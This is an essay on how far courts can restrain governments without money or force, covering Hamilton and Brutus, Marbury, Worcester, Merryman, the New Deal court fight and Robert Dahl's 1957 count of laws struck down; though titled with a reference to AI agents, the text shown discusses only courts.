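# How far courts can restrain governments without money or force, and what this implies for AI agents that check others

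## Why a court's ruling depends on others to carry it out

Judicial review is a court's power to set aside a law or official act because it conflicts with the constitution or another higher law. Americans usually date it from 1803, when, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Marbury v. Madison* (2020) recounts, the Supreme Court first invalidated a law of Congress. A country can have a written constitution without judicial review. The Harvard law professor James Thayer pointed out in 1893 that this was the case in France, Germany and Switzerland. Many countries have adopted judicial review since, including Germany.

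A judge who finds that the government has acted unlawfully can write an opinion and sign an order, but can do little more alone. Courts lack enforcement power, meaning direct control of money or physical force to make others obey. Other officials have to unlock the cell or pay the pension. In the United States, even the marshals who deliver federal court orders answer to the attorney general, who serves under the president. Implementation is what these other officials do to give a ruling practical effect, and much of the research on courts' power is about implementation.

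### What the court asks for

How much help a court needs depends on the kind of ruling. A ruling that forbids something can need none. If a legislature makes it a crime to criticize the governor and the judges hold that law void, they acquit anyone prosecuted under it. Nobody outside the courtroom has to do anything, because the government needed the court's cooperation to convict. Chief Justice John Marshall had this sort of situation in mind in *Marbury*. In the opinion, reproduced in the National Archives' *Marbury v. Madison (1803)*, he reasoned that when a statute conflicts with the constitution, a judge must decide the case by one of them and should choose the constitution.

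A court's prohibition is less effective against officials who can do without a court's help, especially soldiers. But even they must act to break it. To make a forbidden arrest, for example, one person must sign the order and another must carry it out, and either might refuse or worry about being sued later.

When a court orders an official to perform a duty (a writ of mandamus), the official can defeat the order by doing nothing. A judge will also often have trouble telling whether an agency that has not yet processed the claims it was ordered to process is resisting the court or is just slow.

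A ruling that only a new law can satisfy is even harder to enforce. Suppose judges hold that the constitution entitles every poor defendant to a lawyer, but no statute pays for one. The legislature has to pass a bill and find the money. Its members may all say they respect the court and still fail to agree on a bill, and no single member will have disobeyed the court. A judge can threaten to fine an official who refuses to comply, but it is much less clear whom to threaten when the legislature never votes. Some courts get around this by setting a date on which the old law lapses. That turns the demand for a new law back into a prohibition, and it works to the extent that legislators object to losing the old law.

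### Hamilton and Brutus

New Yorkers argued in print about the power of the courts while the states were deciding whether to ratify the Constitution. In *The Federalist 78* (1788), Alexander Hamilton wrote that the executive holds the sword and the legislature commands the purse, while the courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and depend on the executive even to make their judgments effective. He concluded that the judiciary was by far the weakest of the three branches and could never successfully attack the other two. He also thought it could not endanger the people's general liberty as long as it stayed separate from both.

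Hamilton was defending life tenure for federal judges, and he argued that judges so easily "overpowered, awed or influenced" needed at least secure jobs. But in the same essay he expected them to declare void every act contrary to the Constitution, and wrote that without them its reservations of particular rights "would amount to nothing." He did not explain why presidents would enforce rulings against themselves. He did concede that judges would need unusual courage whenever a majority of the public supported the violation.

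An Anti-Federalist, as opponents of the Constitution were known, made the opposite prediction under the name "Brutus". His identity remains uncertain. *Brutus XV* (1788) compared the proposed Supreme Court with the courts of England, where the House of Lords could correct judges' errors and Parliament could pass a new law explaining an old one that judges had misread. The American judges would have no court above them, Congress could not overrule their reading of the Constitution, and nobody could cut their salaries. They could be impeached for crimes, but not for bad judgments. Brutus thought men in that position would soon "feel themselves independent of heaven itself." He expected them to expand federal power slowly, through private lawsuits that the public would not follow, with each decision serving as precedent for the next. An earlier essay, *Brutus XI*, had warned that they could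 "mould the government" into almost any shape they liked.

Brutus argued that nobody could lawfully overrule the judges, while Hamilton argued that the judges depended entirely on others to put their judgments into effect. Both can be right, because a court may have the final say on what the law means and still be unable to enforce its rulings.

Brutus and Hamilton also agree more than they seem to about the danger of a court working with another branch. Brutus imagined Congress passing one law after another at the expense of the states, with the judges approving each of them, so that the Court's rulings would always suit the branch that controlled the money. Hamilton agreed that liberty had everything to fear from a union of the judiciary with another branch. Neither essay gives much reason to think that a court could make a government do something it was determined not to do.

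### Four responses to losing in court

A government that loses in court can comply with the ruling in substance as well as in form. It can evade the ruling by complying in form while keeping most of what the court forbade. It can openly defy the ruling. Or it can act against the court itself by changing its membership, its jurisdiction or the law it applies.

*Ex parte Merryman and Debates on Civil Liberties During the Civil War* (Ragsdale, 2007) describes how the army evaded a court order at the start of the war. Union troops in St. Louis had captured Emmett McDonald, a captain in a secessionist militia. Judge Samuel Treat issued a writ of habeas corpus, an order to bring a prisoner to court and justify holding him. General William Harney replied by letter that McDonald was not in his custody, which was true because the army had by then moved him to Illinois, outside the reach of Treat's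 court. Harney added that he would not have released McDonald anyway. Within weeks the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished Treat's judgeship, but it failed in the Senate.

Attacks on a court's powers are often lawful, and Brutus underestimated Congress's ability to make them. Congress could not reverse a constitutional ruling by statute, but it had considerable power over the court that made the ruling. While *Marbury* was pending, Congress changed the dates of the Supreme Court's term, and the justices did not sit again until February 1803. In 1831 the House debated and rejected a bill to repeal the section of the Judiciary Act that let the Court review state court decisions.

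### Marbury, Worcester and Merryman

In the last days of his presidency, John Adams appointed William Marbury a justice of the peace. Adams signed the commission, the formal document of appointment, and John Marshall, who was still serving as secretary of state, sealed it. But nobody delivered it before Thomas Jefferson became president, and Jefferson forbade delivery. Marbury asked the Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus ordering Jefferson's secretary of state, James Madison, to deliver the commission. Madison declined to appear, apparently because he believed the Court could not compel him.

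Marshall, by now chief justice, held that Marbury had a right to his commission and was entitled to a legal remedy, but that the Supreme Court could not provide it. The clause of the Judiciary Act of 1789 that let Marbury bring his request straight to the Court gave it more jurisdiction than the Constitution allowed, so the clause was void. Because the Court had struck down a grant of power to itself, no official had to act for the ruling to take full effect. A classroom account, LandmarkCases.org's *Marbury v. Madison / Summary of Decision*, describes two risks that Marshall avoided. The Court would have looked weak if he had ordered delivery and Madison had refused, and frightened if he had done nothing. The historian Jack Rakove, in a 1997 essay that the Federal Judicial Center excerpts, judged that the decision had "little palpable import" at the time. That seems right about its effects,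 though the Court's claim that it could strike down laws outlasted the dispute over Marbury's job.

In *Worcester v. Georgia* the Court did issue an order. Georgia had extended its laws over Cherokee land that federal treaties protected, and required white people living there to hold a state license. Samuel Worcester, a missionary, refused to get one, and a Georgia court sentenced him to four years' hard labor. In 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory and reversed his conviction, but Georgia kept him in prison.

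President Andrew Jackson very probably never gave the response attributed to him: "John Marshall has made his decision; now let him enforce it." Longaker (1956), in *Andrew Jackson and the Judiciary*, traced the line to an 1864 book by the newspaper editor Horace Greeley, who credited a man who had been a Massachusetts congressman in 1832. Goranson (2025), in *now let him enforce it*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, found it in the *New York Tribune* of November 27, 1861, still 29 years after the event. Greeley edited the *Tribune*, so this may well be the same testimony. Goranson wonders whether the words were the congressman's own version of Jackson's view. Jackson did write, in a letter of April 1832, that the decision "has fell still born" and that the Court could not coerce Georgia.

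The remark would also have been odd procedurally. The law professor Steve Vladeck points out in *What Really Happened in Worcester v. Georgia?* that neither Jackson nor the federal government was a party to the case. The U.S. Supreme Court directed its mandate to the Georgia court that had convicted Worcester. According to Levy (1986), in *Cherokee Indian Cases*, the Supreme Court could send a federal marshal only after the Georgia court had refused to comply and the Supreme Court had a record of the refusal. It could not take the matter up until its next term. On this account, Jackson took no action because he did not yet have to.

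Longaker disagrees and thinks Jackson did defy the Court. He argues that an 1802 statute could have supported federal action against Georgia, and that a president who wanted to act would have found a way. He also cites Jackson's removal of Worcester from a postmastership, but the letter he gives as evidence dates from April 1831, well before the ruling. Levy and Vladeck have the stronger argument on the narrow point, because the Court had not ordered the president to do anything. Longaker is more convincing about how Jackson would have responded to such an order. Jackson wanted the Cherokee moved west of the Mississippi, doubted that the militia would march against Georgians, and needed Georgia's support against South Carolina, where a movement to nullify federal law was growing.

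Jackson's quarrel with South Carolina got Worcester out of prison. Once Jackson was denouncing one state for resisting federal law, Georgia's resistance embarrassed him, and he persuaded its governor to distance the state from the nullifiers by freeing the missionary. *Supreme Court Mandate to Carry the Judgment into Execution*, on the National Archives' teaching site DocsTeach, dates the pardon to 1833. The Court had ordered Worcester's release, but he was freed for reasons that had little to do with that order. The Cherokee, whose rights the ruling had upheld, still lost their land when the government removed them by force in 1838.

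In *Ex parte Merryman*, an army general refused to obey a court order. In May 1861 soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland planter they suspected of being an officer in an armed secessionist company, and took him to Fort McHenry. Chief Justice Roger Taney issued a writ of habeas corpus ordering General George Cadwalader to bring Merryman to court. Cadwalader refused, saying that President Abraham Lincoln had authorized officers to suspend the writ. Taney then summoned the general to answer for contempt, but a guard at the fort turned away the deputy marshal who came to deliver the summons.

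Taney responded with an opinion holding that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus. He wrote that he had met "a force too strong for me to overcome", and he had the papers sent to Lincoln. In the opinion, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Ex Parte Merryman*, he also offered an answer to the question Hamilton left open, arguing that the president has a constitutional duty to help the courts when someone resists them by force. That may be sound law, but it was not much use against a president whose own officers were resisting the court.

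Tillman (2023) disputes the common claim that Lincoln defied this ruling, on the grounds that Taney never ordered the president, the army or Cadwalader to release Merryman. Vladeck, in *Lincoln, Taney, and Ex parte Merryman*, notes that a habeas writ at the time only opened the proceeding. The correction is fair to Lincoln, but it is a weaker defense of Cadwalader, who openly refused a direct order to produce Merryman. Ragsdale concludes that Taney "avoided any order he could not enforce."

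Merryman's later case illustrates how a court can restrain a government that needs its ruling. A grand jury indicted him for treason that July, and he went home on bail the same summer. The government could not convict him without a court. Taney had been unable to free Merryman from the fort, but he helped keep him from being convicted by postponing the Maryland treason cases. Taney then fell too ill to hear them, and prosecutors could not expect impartial juries. Neither Merryman nor anyone named in the nearly sixty other treason indictments in Maryland ever stood trial. In 1863 Congress gave Lincoln the power to suspend the writ, which even Taney's reading of the Constitution allowed it to do.

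### What obedience can and cannot reveal

Counting how often governments obey courts may not distinguish a powerful court from a deferential one, because a court that asks only for what it will get can have a perfect record. Judges who expect disobedience may defer by upholding or softening what they would otherwise strike down, and the political scientist Georg Vanberg has modeled this deference formally. Such a count would record no disobedience in *Marbury* or in *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia*, the tribe's own suit against the state, which the Court declined to hear in 1831. Marshall wrote there that restraining Georgia's government and "its physical force" came too close to exercising political power. Shortly before, Georgia had hanged a Cherokee man known as Corn Tassel in open contempt of a writ that Marshall had issued.

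Counting the laws that a court strikes down can also mislead because legislators may avoid passing laws they expect it to reject. Hamilton expected legislators who foresaw objections from the judges to "qualify their attempts", and he thought this influence mattered more than most people realized. In *Brutus XII*, which the Federal Judicial Center reprints, Brutus likewise predicted that Congress would not readily pass laws it knew the courts would refuse to execute, but would go as far as it thought they would allow. If they were right, a court that never strikes down a law might be so strong that legislators don't test it, or it might equally be too timid to strike one down.

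*Worcester* is a better test of judicial power than any number of cases in which everyone complied, because at least one justice in the majority expected the ruling to be defied. In a private letter about the case, Justice Joseph Story predicted that Georgia would defy the Court and that the president would give the Court no support. "The Court," he wrote, "has done its duty." Letters like Story's are scarce, so most research has had to rely on the public record of rulings and statutes. For example, the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 count of the federal laws that the Supreme Court had struck down does not include bills that sponsors weakened so that the Court would uphold them.

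## Dahl's 1957 count of laws struck down by the Supreme Court

Robert Dahl published his count twenty years after the Supreme Court fought President Franklin Roosevelt over the New Deal, the laws Congress passed in response to the Great Depression. Dahl thought the Court could rarely delay a determined government for more than a few years. The New Deal is the obvious objection, because no earlier Court had struck down so many laws so quickly.

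### The fight over the New Deal

Roosevelt took office in March 1933, and his administration put off court tests of the new laws as long as it could. According to *The Origins of Franklin D. Roosevelt's "Court-Packing" Plan* (Leuchtenburg, 1966), the Court did not rule on one until January 1935. It then struck down some provisions on the oil trade, but only for procedural defects that Congress could easily fix.

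The gold cases worried the government far more. Congress had canceled the clauses in bonds and other contracts that promised payment in gold, and losing in court could add nearly $70 billion to the country's debt. Roosevelt prepared to defy the Court. He had a radio address drafted saying that neither he nor Congress could "stand idly by" while the ruling took effect. He also had a proclamation ready that would have banned, for ninety days, any contract payment except at the gold price he had set. His attorney general told the cabinet that if the government lost, Congress should add justices at once.

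The government won by five votes to four, so Roosevelt never gave the speech. But in one of the cases, *Perry v. United States*, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes held that Congress had no power to break the promise in the government's own bonds. He also found that the bondholder had suffered no loss and could collect nothing. As in *Marbury*, the chief justice ruled against the government on the law but issued no order that it could disobey. It is unclear whether Hughes guessed what Roosevelt was planning, though a syndicated columnist had already suggested that a president might respond to such a ruling by asking where the Constitution let the Court nullify a law.

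After that the government lost often. In May 1935 the Court struck down pensions for railroad workers by five votes to four. On May 27 it unanimously struck down a law to help indebted farmers and, in *Schechter Poultry*, the industrial codes at the center of Roosevelt's recovery program. It also ruled that day that the president could not fire members of independent commissions at will. In 1936 the justices struck down the main farm program, a law regulating the coal industry and a municipal bankruptcy law. That June, in *Tipaldo*, they rejected New York's minimum wage for women. Even Herbert Hoover, Roosevelt's Republican predecessor, responded by calling for a constitutional amendment.

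Roosevelt said almost nothing about the Court during the 1936 campaign and won all but two of the 48 states. On February 5, 1937, he asked Congress to let him appoint an extra justice for each one who had not retired by the age of 70, which could have enlarged the Court from nine justices to fifteen. He said the old justices had fallen behind in their work. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *FDR & the Court-packing Controversy* (2022), Chief Justice Hughes wrote to the Senate that they had not, and even the liberal justices opposed the plan.

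On March 29, in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*, the Court upheld Washington State's minimum wage law. The law was much like the New York law it had struck down ten months earlier, but Justice Owen Roberts had changed sides. Over the next weeks the Court also upheld the Social Security Act and federal regulation of labor relations. In May, Willis Van Devanter, one of four consistently conservative justices, announced that he would retire.

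Roosevelt pressed on with his bill and lost. Seven of the ten senators who signed the Judiciary Committee's report against it belonged to his own party. The report, excerpted in the Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *New Deal Legislation*, objected that the bill "applies force to the judiciary." The majority leader, Joseph Robinson, had been promised enough votes to pass a revised version, but he died in July during the debate, and support collapsed. The final Senate vote, 70 to 20 according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, sent the bill back to committee. In the House, the bill had never left committee.

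Fear of Roosevelt's plan could not have decided Roberts's vote in the minimum wage case. Ho and Quinn (2009), in *Did a Switch in Time Save Nine?*, note that the justices voted on December 19, 1936, seven weeks before Roosevelt announced it. They split four to four and waited for Justice Harlan Stone, who was ill. People joked at the time that Roberts's "switch in time saved nine," and the Supreme Court Historical Society attributes the change partly to fear of the plan.

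Ho and Quinn also measured how far Roberts had moved, using the Court's divided decisions from the 1931 to 1940 terms. He sided with all three liberals in 18% of these cases in the term that began in 1935, and in 73% in the next term. They think he most likely moved early in that second term, soon after the election, but do not try to explain why. Roosevelt's landslide is a plausible reason. Another is a more general fear of what Roosevelt might do to the Court, since a magazine had reported as early as January 1934 that people in his circle were talking about a fifteen-member Court. The formal plan could have influenced only the later votes.

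### Lawmaking majorities and the four-year window

Dahl tested a common defense of judicial review, that the Court protects minorities from majorities. In *The Supreme Court and National Policy Making* (1976), Casper called Dahl's article "perhaps the most influential account" of the Court's role in recent years, though he went on to criticize it.

In *Decision-Making in a Democracy*, Dahl explained that he could not run the test directly because there was no reliable record of what most Americans wanted each time the Court struck down a law. Scientific opinion polls were too recent to cover most of the Court's history. Only 40 to 60 percent of adults voted in elections, and their votes showed only which candidates they preferred, so someone who voted for Roosevelt in 1936 might have disliked half of his laws.

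Dahl therefore used the laws themselves as evidence. A majority of those voting in the House and in the Senate had passed each federal law the Court struck down, normally with the president's approval. He called this combination a lawmaking majority and treated it as a stand-in for a national majority, though he conceded that he did so on "somewhat uncertain grounds." The available polls suggested to him that Congress was not far out of line with public opinion.

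By 1957 the Court had struck down 86 provisions of federal law in 78 cases. But a ruling against an old law may not have thwarted anyone in power. If Congress passed a law in 1880 and the Court struck it down in 1900, most of its supporters might be out of office, and their successors might welcome the ruling. Dahl therefore set aside the 40 cases in which the law was more than four years old. In the other 38, there was at least a fair chance that the majority behind the law still held power. He did not say why he chose four years, though that is the length of a presidential term.

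He then judged whether each of the 38 cases involved major or minor policy from the lawmaking majority's point of view and checked what Congress and the president did next.

| What followed the ruling | Major policy | Minor policy |
|---|---|---|
| Congress and the president reversed the policy result | 17 | 2 |
| Congress did nothing | 0 | 12 |
| Other or unclear | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 15 |

Congress and the president got their way in 17 of the 23 major cases, or 74%. Seven of those 17 were New Deal cases, but Congress and the president still got their way in 10 of the 15 cases outside the New Deal, or 67%.

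In two of the six major cases without a clear reversal, the Court struck down measures against supporters of the Confederacy, passed by a Republican majority that was falling apart. Two more concerned a wartime price control law that expired three days after the ruling. In another, the Court exempted stock dividends from income tax, and a year later Congress taxed the actual income from such stock.

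The sixth is *Schechter*, where Dahl's reading is open to dispute. The industrial codes were due to expire within three weeks anyway, and Dahl wrote that Roosevelt was relieved to be rid of them and that the Court would not have stopped him if he had really wanted them. But Leuchtenburg writes that the ruling infuriated Roosevelt, who believed in the codes and kept trying to revive them in later years. On that account, the Court permanently blocked something a popular president wanted. Dahl could reply that Roosevelt no longer had a majority behind him, since the codes had more opponents than supporters by 1935, as Leuchtenburg also says. That may be right, but it is risky to infer how much a majority wanted a policy from whether the policy came back. By that test, any policy the Court blocked for good would count as one the majority did not want enough, so no case could show that the Court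 had prevailed.

### Replacing the judges

Dahl attributed these results to presidents' regular appointment of new justices. Over the Court's history, a new justice had arrived every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to appoint about two in a four-year term. Presidents seldom choose people who oppose their policies, and the Senate would be unlikely to confirm such nominees. The dominant views on the Court are therefore "never for long out of line" with those dominant in Congress and the White House.

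Roosevelt waited more than four years for his first appointment. Dahl put the odds against so long a wait at four to one, or a 20% chance, based on a table of the gaps between appointments, 18% of which lasted four years or more.

A simple model, in which vacancies come at random at a constant rate of one every 22 months, gives a lower figure. The chance of no vacancy for *t* months is then e^(−*t*/22). For a 48-month term this is e^(−2.18), or about 11%, so the odds against it are roughly eight to one. The model has some historical support. Cole (2010), in *Updating a Classic*, reports that the statistician W. A. Wallis found that the yearly number of vacancies from 1837 to 1932 followed a Poisson distribution, which is what a constant rate would produce.

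Much of the difference between 18% and 11% probably comes from how Dahl measured the gaps. His source gave only the year of each appointment, so he seems to have subtracted one year from the other. That would count the gap between appointments in December 1900 and January 1904 as four years, though it was just over three. It would also make short gaps look longer. At a constant rate, 42% of gaps should last less than a year, but only 21% do in Dahl's table. Subtracting calendar years in the model lowers that 42% to 23% and raises the share of gaps of four years or more from 11% to 15%. The remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

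The actual record also falls between the two estimates. By the dates in the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Supreme Court Nominations*, presidents made no appointment in 6 of the 42 four-year terms between 1789 and 1957, or 14%. These were Roosevelt's first term and one term each of James Madison, James Monroe, Andrew Johnson, Woodrow Wilson and Calvin Coolidge. (Leuchtenburg counted only two such full terms, Johnson's and Roosevelt's.) Without Johnson's term, when Congress barred him from filling vacancies, the share is 5 of 41, or 12%. Roosevelt was unluckier than Dahl's odds imply, but a term like his still occurred about once every thirty years.

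A constant rate doesn't account for justices choosing when to retire. King (1987), in *Presidential Appointments to the Supreme Court*, found that the expected number of appointments varies from year to year with measurable factors. In the 1930s the Court was the oldest in its history, which should have made vacancies more likely, but its conservatives seemed determined to stay as long as Roosevelt was president. Congress made leaving more attractive with a law that let justices retire on full salary. The Senate passed the bill by 76 to 4 on February 26, 1937 (Voteview, *75th Congress > Senate > Vote 15*), and Van Devanter announced his departure that May.

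Morrison (1977), in *Franklin D. Roosevelt and the Supreme Court*, argues that Roosevelt did not need his plan because a vacancy was very likely to open soon. Under the constant-rate model, he had an 89% chance of at least one in his second term. A vacancy left by one of the liberals would have gained him nothing, but the Court was so often divided five to four that replacing one conservative could have been enough.

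Dahl's further claim that with average luck the battle would never have happened is probably too strong. Two Roosevelt appointees might well have saved the railroad pensions and the coal law, but all nine justices voted against the government in *Schechter*. Over a longer period, Dahl's mechanism worked much as he described. By the summer of 1941, Roosevelt had appointed seven of the nine justices and promoted Stone to chief justice. Ho and Quinn also attribute the Court's lasting change overwhelmingly to Roosevelt's appointees. Roberts, whose vote was needed to uphold the minimum wage law in 1937, was within a few terms the most conservative justice left.

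### Longshoremen, income tax and child labor

Dahl conceded that some reversals took a long time. Of the ten reversals outside the New Deal, Congress and the president completed four within a year. The other six took what he called "a long struggle," though they came from only three disputes.

In 1920 the Court struck down a workers' compensation law for longshoremen and other harbor workers. Congress passed a new one in 1922, which the Court struck down in 1924. Congress passed a third in 1927, which the Court upheld in 1932.

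The Court struck down the federal income tax in 1895. Its later decisions narrowed the ruling somewhat, but removing the obstacle took a constitutional amendment. President William Howard Taft recommended one in 1909, and the states completed ratification in 1913, eighteen years after the ruling.

The dispute over child labor took the longest to resolve. Congress banned child labor in 1916 under its power over interstate commerce, but the Court struck down the ban in 1918 by five votes to four. McReynolds, whom President Wilson had appointed in 1914, voted with the majority against one of Wilson's reforms. Congress then tried to end child labor with a tax, which the Court struck down in 1922. Congress passed a constitutional amendment in 1924, but too few states ratified it. Congress passed another ban in 1938, and a Court made up mostly of Roosevelt's appointees upheld it in 1941, 25 years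 after the first law.

Dahl's table accurately lists these rulings as reversed, but that overstates Congress's success, because the Court had let employers keep children in their mills for about twenty years. A delay that long should probably count as restraint on a government, even if the government wins in the end.

The three disputes also show that replacing judges was only one way to get around the Court. New judges settled the child labor question, but an amendment settled the income tax, and Congress redrafted the harbor workers law until the Court accepted it. In the four quick cases, new judges hardly had time to make a difference. Dahl claimed only that Congress had reversed the policy result, not necessarily the Court's interpretation of the Constitution. The government often got what it wanted by means the Court allowed.

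### The Court as part of the ruling alliance

Dahl still thought the Court served a purpose. In his view, lasting alliances dominate American politics for decades at a time, as the Jacksonians did before the Civil War and the New Deal Democrats did after 1932. He thought the Court belongs to the alliance in power and supports its main policies, except while one alliance is replacing another.

Dahl thought the Court had real influence within those limits. He compared it to a powerful committee chairman in Congress, who cannot defeat a policy that the rest of the leadership agrees on but can often decide its timing, its details and how well it works. The Court's main asset is that Americans accept its readings of the Constitution as legitimate. When it upholds a new policy, it gives that policy some of its legitimacy, and Dahl considered this its main task. He added that at its best the Court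 also gives legitimacy to the basic rules of democracy. But it risks its own legitimacy when it opposes the governing alliance, as he thought it had done in *Dred Scott*, the 1857 ruling for slaveholders, and in the early New Deal cases.

Dahl thought the Court was most effective when it set limits for state governments, regions, agencies and individual officials. This fits what happened to Samuel Worcester, whom Georgia released only once President Jackson had his own reasons to want him freed. A state that resists the Supreme Court may also face the president and Congress, but the Court has no such help when the president and Congress are the ones resisting. Dahl explained the then-recent rulings against school segregation in a related way, suggesting that they matched norms already widespread among political leaders.

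Dahl found little evidence in the 78 cases that the Court protects basic rights on the few occasions when a majority turns tyrannical, as its defenders might claim. Up to 1957 the Court had never struck down a federal law for violating the First Amendment, which protects speech and religion. It had enforced other basic liberties, such as those of criminal defendants, in fewer than ten cases, and Dahl doubted that Congress had cared much about the laws involved. In about fifteen cases, the Court had protected a privileged group, such as slaveholders or employers, at the expense of a weaker one, such as slaves or workers.

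### What the count leaves out

Dahl counted only federal statutes, which leaves out much of the New Deal fight. *Tipaldo*, which did more than any other ruling to turn people against the Court, concerned a New York law, and *Parrish*, the best-known sign of the Court's retreat, concerned a Washington State law. The ruling that stopped Roosevelt from firing commissioners struck down no statute. The count does include *Perry* as one of the seven New Deal reversals, although the government had kept its money from the start.

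The four-year rule also fits poorly with Dahl's theory. If alliances last for decades, a law can be ten years old while the alliance that passed it is still in power. The rule excludes *Adkins v. Children's Hospital*, the 1923 case in which the Court struck down a minimum wage for women in Washington, D.C., less than five years after Congress enacted it. That precedent lasted until *Parrish*. The rule also excludes *Dred Scott*, because the law at issue dated from 1820, yet Dahl used the case to illustrate the danger of fighting the ruling alliance.

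Dahl himself divided the laws into major and minor policy, and he called the division "rather arbitrary" in places. Congress responded in some way to nearly all the rulings he classed as major and ignored most of those he classed as minor. This could be because Congress fights for what it cares about, or because a law looked minor to Dahl when Congress had not fought for it. He named the cases, so others can check his choices, but he gave no rule for making them.

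The 23 major rulings also amount to fewer than 23 independent tests. Dahl's footnotes name only fourteen of the fifteen major cases from outside the New Deal, and he probably reaches fifteen by counting two income tax decisions of 1895 separately. Several other cases also come in pairs. If Congress often weakened bills in advance, or the justices often upheld laws to avoid a fight, the cases in the count are the ones in which one side misjudged the other, and they may be poor evidence of what happens in an ordinary year.

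Dahl's figure of 17 out of 23 is still good evidence that Congress and the president could usually get a major policy past the Court if they kept trying. It is much weaker evidence about whether officials obey the Court. Every ruling Dahl counted was a refusal to apply a law, the kind of ruling that needs the least help from anyone else. He mentioned no case in which officials kept enforcing a law after the Court had struck it down. The government's victories in his count all came by lawful means, through new laws, new judges and one constitutional amendment.

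## Tests of Dahl's claim since 1957

Soon after Dahl published his count, the Supreme Court began striking down federal laws about three times as often as before. Researchers have since tested his claim on those later cases, on kinds of rulings he left out, and on a Court whose justices serve much longer. Several found, as he did, that the Court seldom blocks what Congress and the president currently want. They disagree about why, and appointments now look like a weaker explanation than Dahl thought.

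### Casper's added cases

Casper listed 28 cases from 1958 to 1974 in which the Court struck down a federal law, or more than three every two years, compared with about one every two years up to 1957. The laws were also of a different kind. Dahl had found no case in which the Court struck down a federal law under the First Amendment, but in 1965, in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, it struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing to deliver Communist propaganda mailed from abroad. Four other cases on Casper's list concerned laws that took away people's citizenship, and four concerned laws against members of the Communist Party.

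These cases count against Dahl's doubt that the Court protects unpopular minorities, but they are weaker evidence that it can stop a majority in power. Most of the laws were more than four years old, and Dahl could reply that the majority that feared Communists in 1950 had largely dissolved by the mid-1960s. The most prominent clash with a recent majority began when Congress lowered the voting age to 18 in June 1970. That December, in *Oregon v. Mitchell*, the Court held that Congress could not do so for state elections. By July 1971 Congress and the states had overturned the ruling by amending the Constitution.

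Casper also objected to what Dahl counted. According to Handberg and Hill's (1980) summary in *Court Curbing, Court Reversals, and Judicial Review*, he argued that Dahl's coding made it almost impossible for the Court to show any power. It omitted statutory interpretation, for example, in which judges decide what a law means without striking it down. Congress had exempted religious objectors from the military draft and defined religious belief by reference to a Supreme Being. In 1965 the Court extended the exemption to a man who left open whether God existed, and in 1970 to one who had said his objection was not religious. Neither case would appear in Dahl's count. In the Court's 1972 term, the federal government was a party in 69 of the 164 cases with full opinions, and Casper noted that many of those 69 raised no constitutional question.

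Congress can override a court's reading of a statute by passing a new law, so these rulings are easier to reverse than constitutional ones. But passing a bill takes votes and time, and a reading that Congress would never have enacted can survive because too few members care enough to change it.

Casper also added rulings on state and local law, such as those that ordered states to draw legislative districts of equal population and barred official prayers in public schools. Funston (1975), in *The Supreme Court and Critical Elections*, had already argued that one cannot logically infer anything about the Court and national majorities from rulings against states. Such rulings also fit Dahl's own view that the Court is most effective against states. But Funston's argument seems too strong, because the districting and prayer rulings angered Congress too. In 1966 a majority of the senators voting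 supported a constitutional amendment on each subject, but neither amendment got the required two thirds. The Court can evidently prevail against a majority that is too small to amend the Constitution.

### Does the Court resist new majorities?

Dahl made an exception for periods when one governing alliance is replacing another. Political scientists call such a change a partisan realignment, and they call the elections that produce it critical elections. Gates (1984), in *The American Supreme Court and Electoral Realignment*, describes a realignment as a rapid change in the political agenda that brings a large and lasting shift in party support. If Dahl was right, the Court should strike down more laws in these periods, since most of its members come from the old alliance.

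Funston tested Dahl's claim using federal laws the Supreme Court struck down between 1801 and 1969. He compared the yearly rate in four realignment periods with the rate in all other years. The Court struck down laws 1.2 times as often during realignments, and it struck down laws no more than four years old 3.1 times as often.

Canon and Ulmer (1976) replied in *The Supreme Court and Critical Elections* that Funston had miscounted the years. His realignment periods each lasted nine years, because they included both the first and last election years, as in 1928 to 1936, but he had divided by eight. With the correction, the Court was hardly more active overall during realignments (a ratio of 1.05), though it still struck down recent laws much more often (2.60).

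Even that result depends heavily on the New Deal. Funston admitted in a note that most of the cases from his realignment periods fell between 1928 and 1936. He suggested that the Court had more federal laws to review by then, but adjusting for that would also shrink the difference he was trying to explain. Gates later examined 743 cases in which the Court had struck down state or federal policies before and after realignments. Sorauf, in *The Supreme Court and Partisan Realignment*, a review of Gates's 1992 book, reports that the Court clearly clashed with the elected branches only after the 1932 realignment. Dahl's exception may be real, but it fits one episode better than a recurring pattern.

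The political scientist David Adamany thought Dahl had also underestimated the damage the Court does in such a period. As Handberg and Hill summarize his account, fighting the Court distracts a new majority's leaders and weakens their hold on a loose alliance. When the Court finally approves the new policies, it may appear to be surrendering "to superior force" and so add little to the policies' legitimacy. Roosevelt's experience in 1937, though again a single case, fits this account well, since senators from his own party helped defeat his plan for the Court.

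Handberg and Hill followed Casper's suggestion to look beyond rulings that struck down laws. They collected every case from 1801 to 1957 in which the federal government was a main party, and found that it won 62% of them. They then looked at periods when members of Congress introduced many bills to restrict the Court. Members introduced 37 such bills from 1935 to 1937, for example, compared with only 2 from 1939 to 1954. The government won 64% of its cases in the four years before the 1935–37 conflict, 57% during it and 72% in the four years after. Its win rate dipped and recovered in a similar way in the early 1920s, but followed no steady pattern in the nineteenth century.

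It is unclear whether the recovery after 1937 came from frightened justices or new ones, because Roosevelt was replacing the justices at the same time. The measure also gives a dispute over a supply contract the same weight as *Schechter*. Handberg and Hill concluded that the Court lends legitimacy to the government but is also a significant power in its own right. A government that loses nearly four cases in ten clearly does not control the Court, though it may be losing mostly on matters that are not essential to it.

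### Politicians who want the judges to decide

Dahl's test requires a majority for the Court to support or oppose. Graber (1993), in *The Nonmajoritarian Difficulty*, pointed out that some of the most disruptive issues have no such majority, because the governing party is split. The New Deal Democrats, for instance, included both Southern segregationists and Northern opponents of segregation. Leaders hold such a party together by campaigning on what its members agree about, and they prefer to keep the divisive issue out of elections.

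Politicians can avoid blame for a hard decision by leaving it to the states, an agency or the courts. In the courts, activists are often suing already, and the judges don't face election. The politicians may also get a policy that they favor but could not openly campaign for. This gives the judges some protection too, because leaders who wanted the Court to settle an issue are unlikely to attack its powers afterward, even if they complain about the result.

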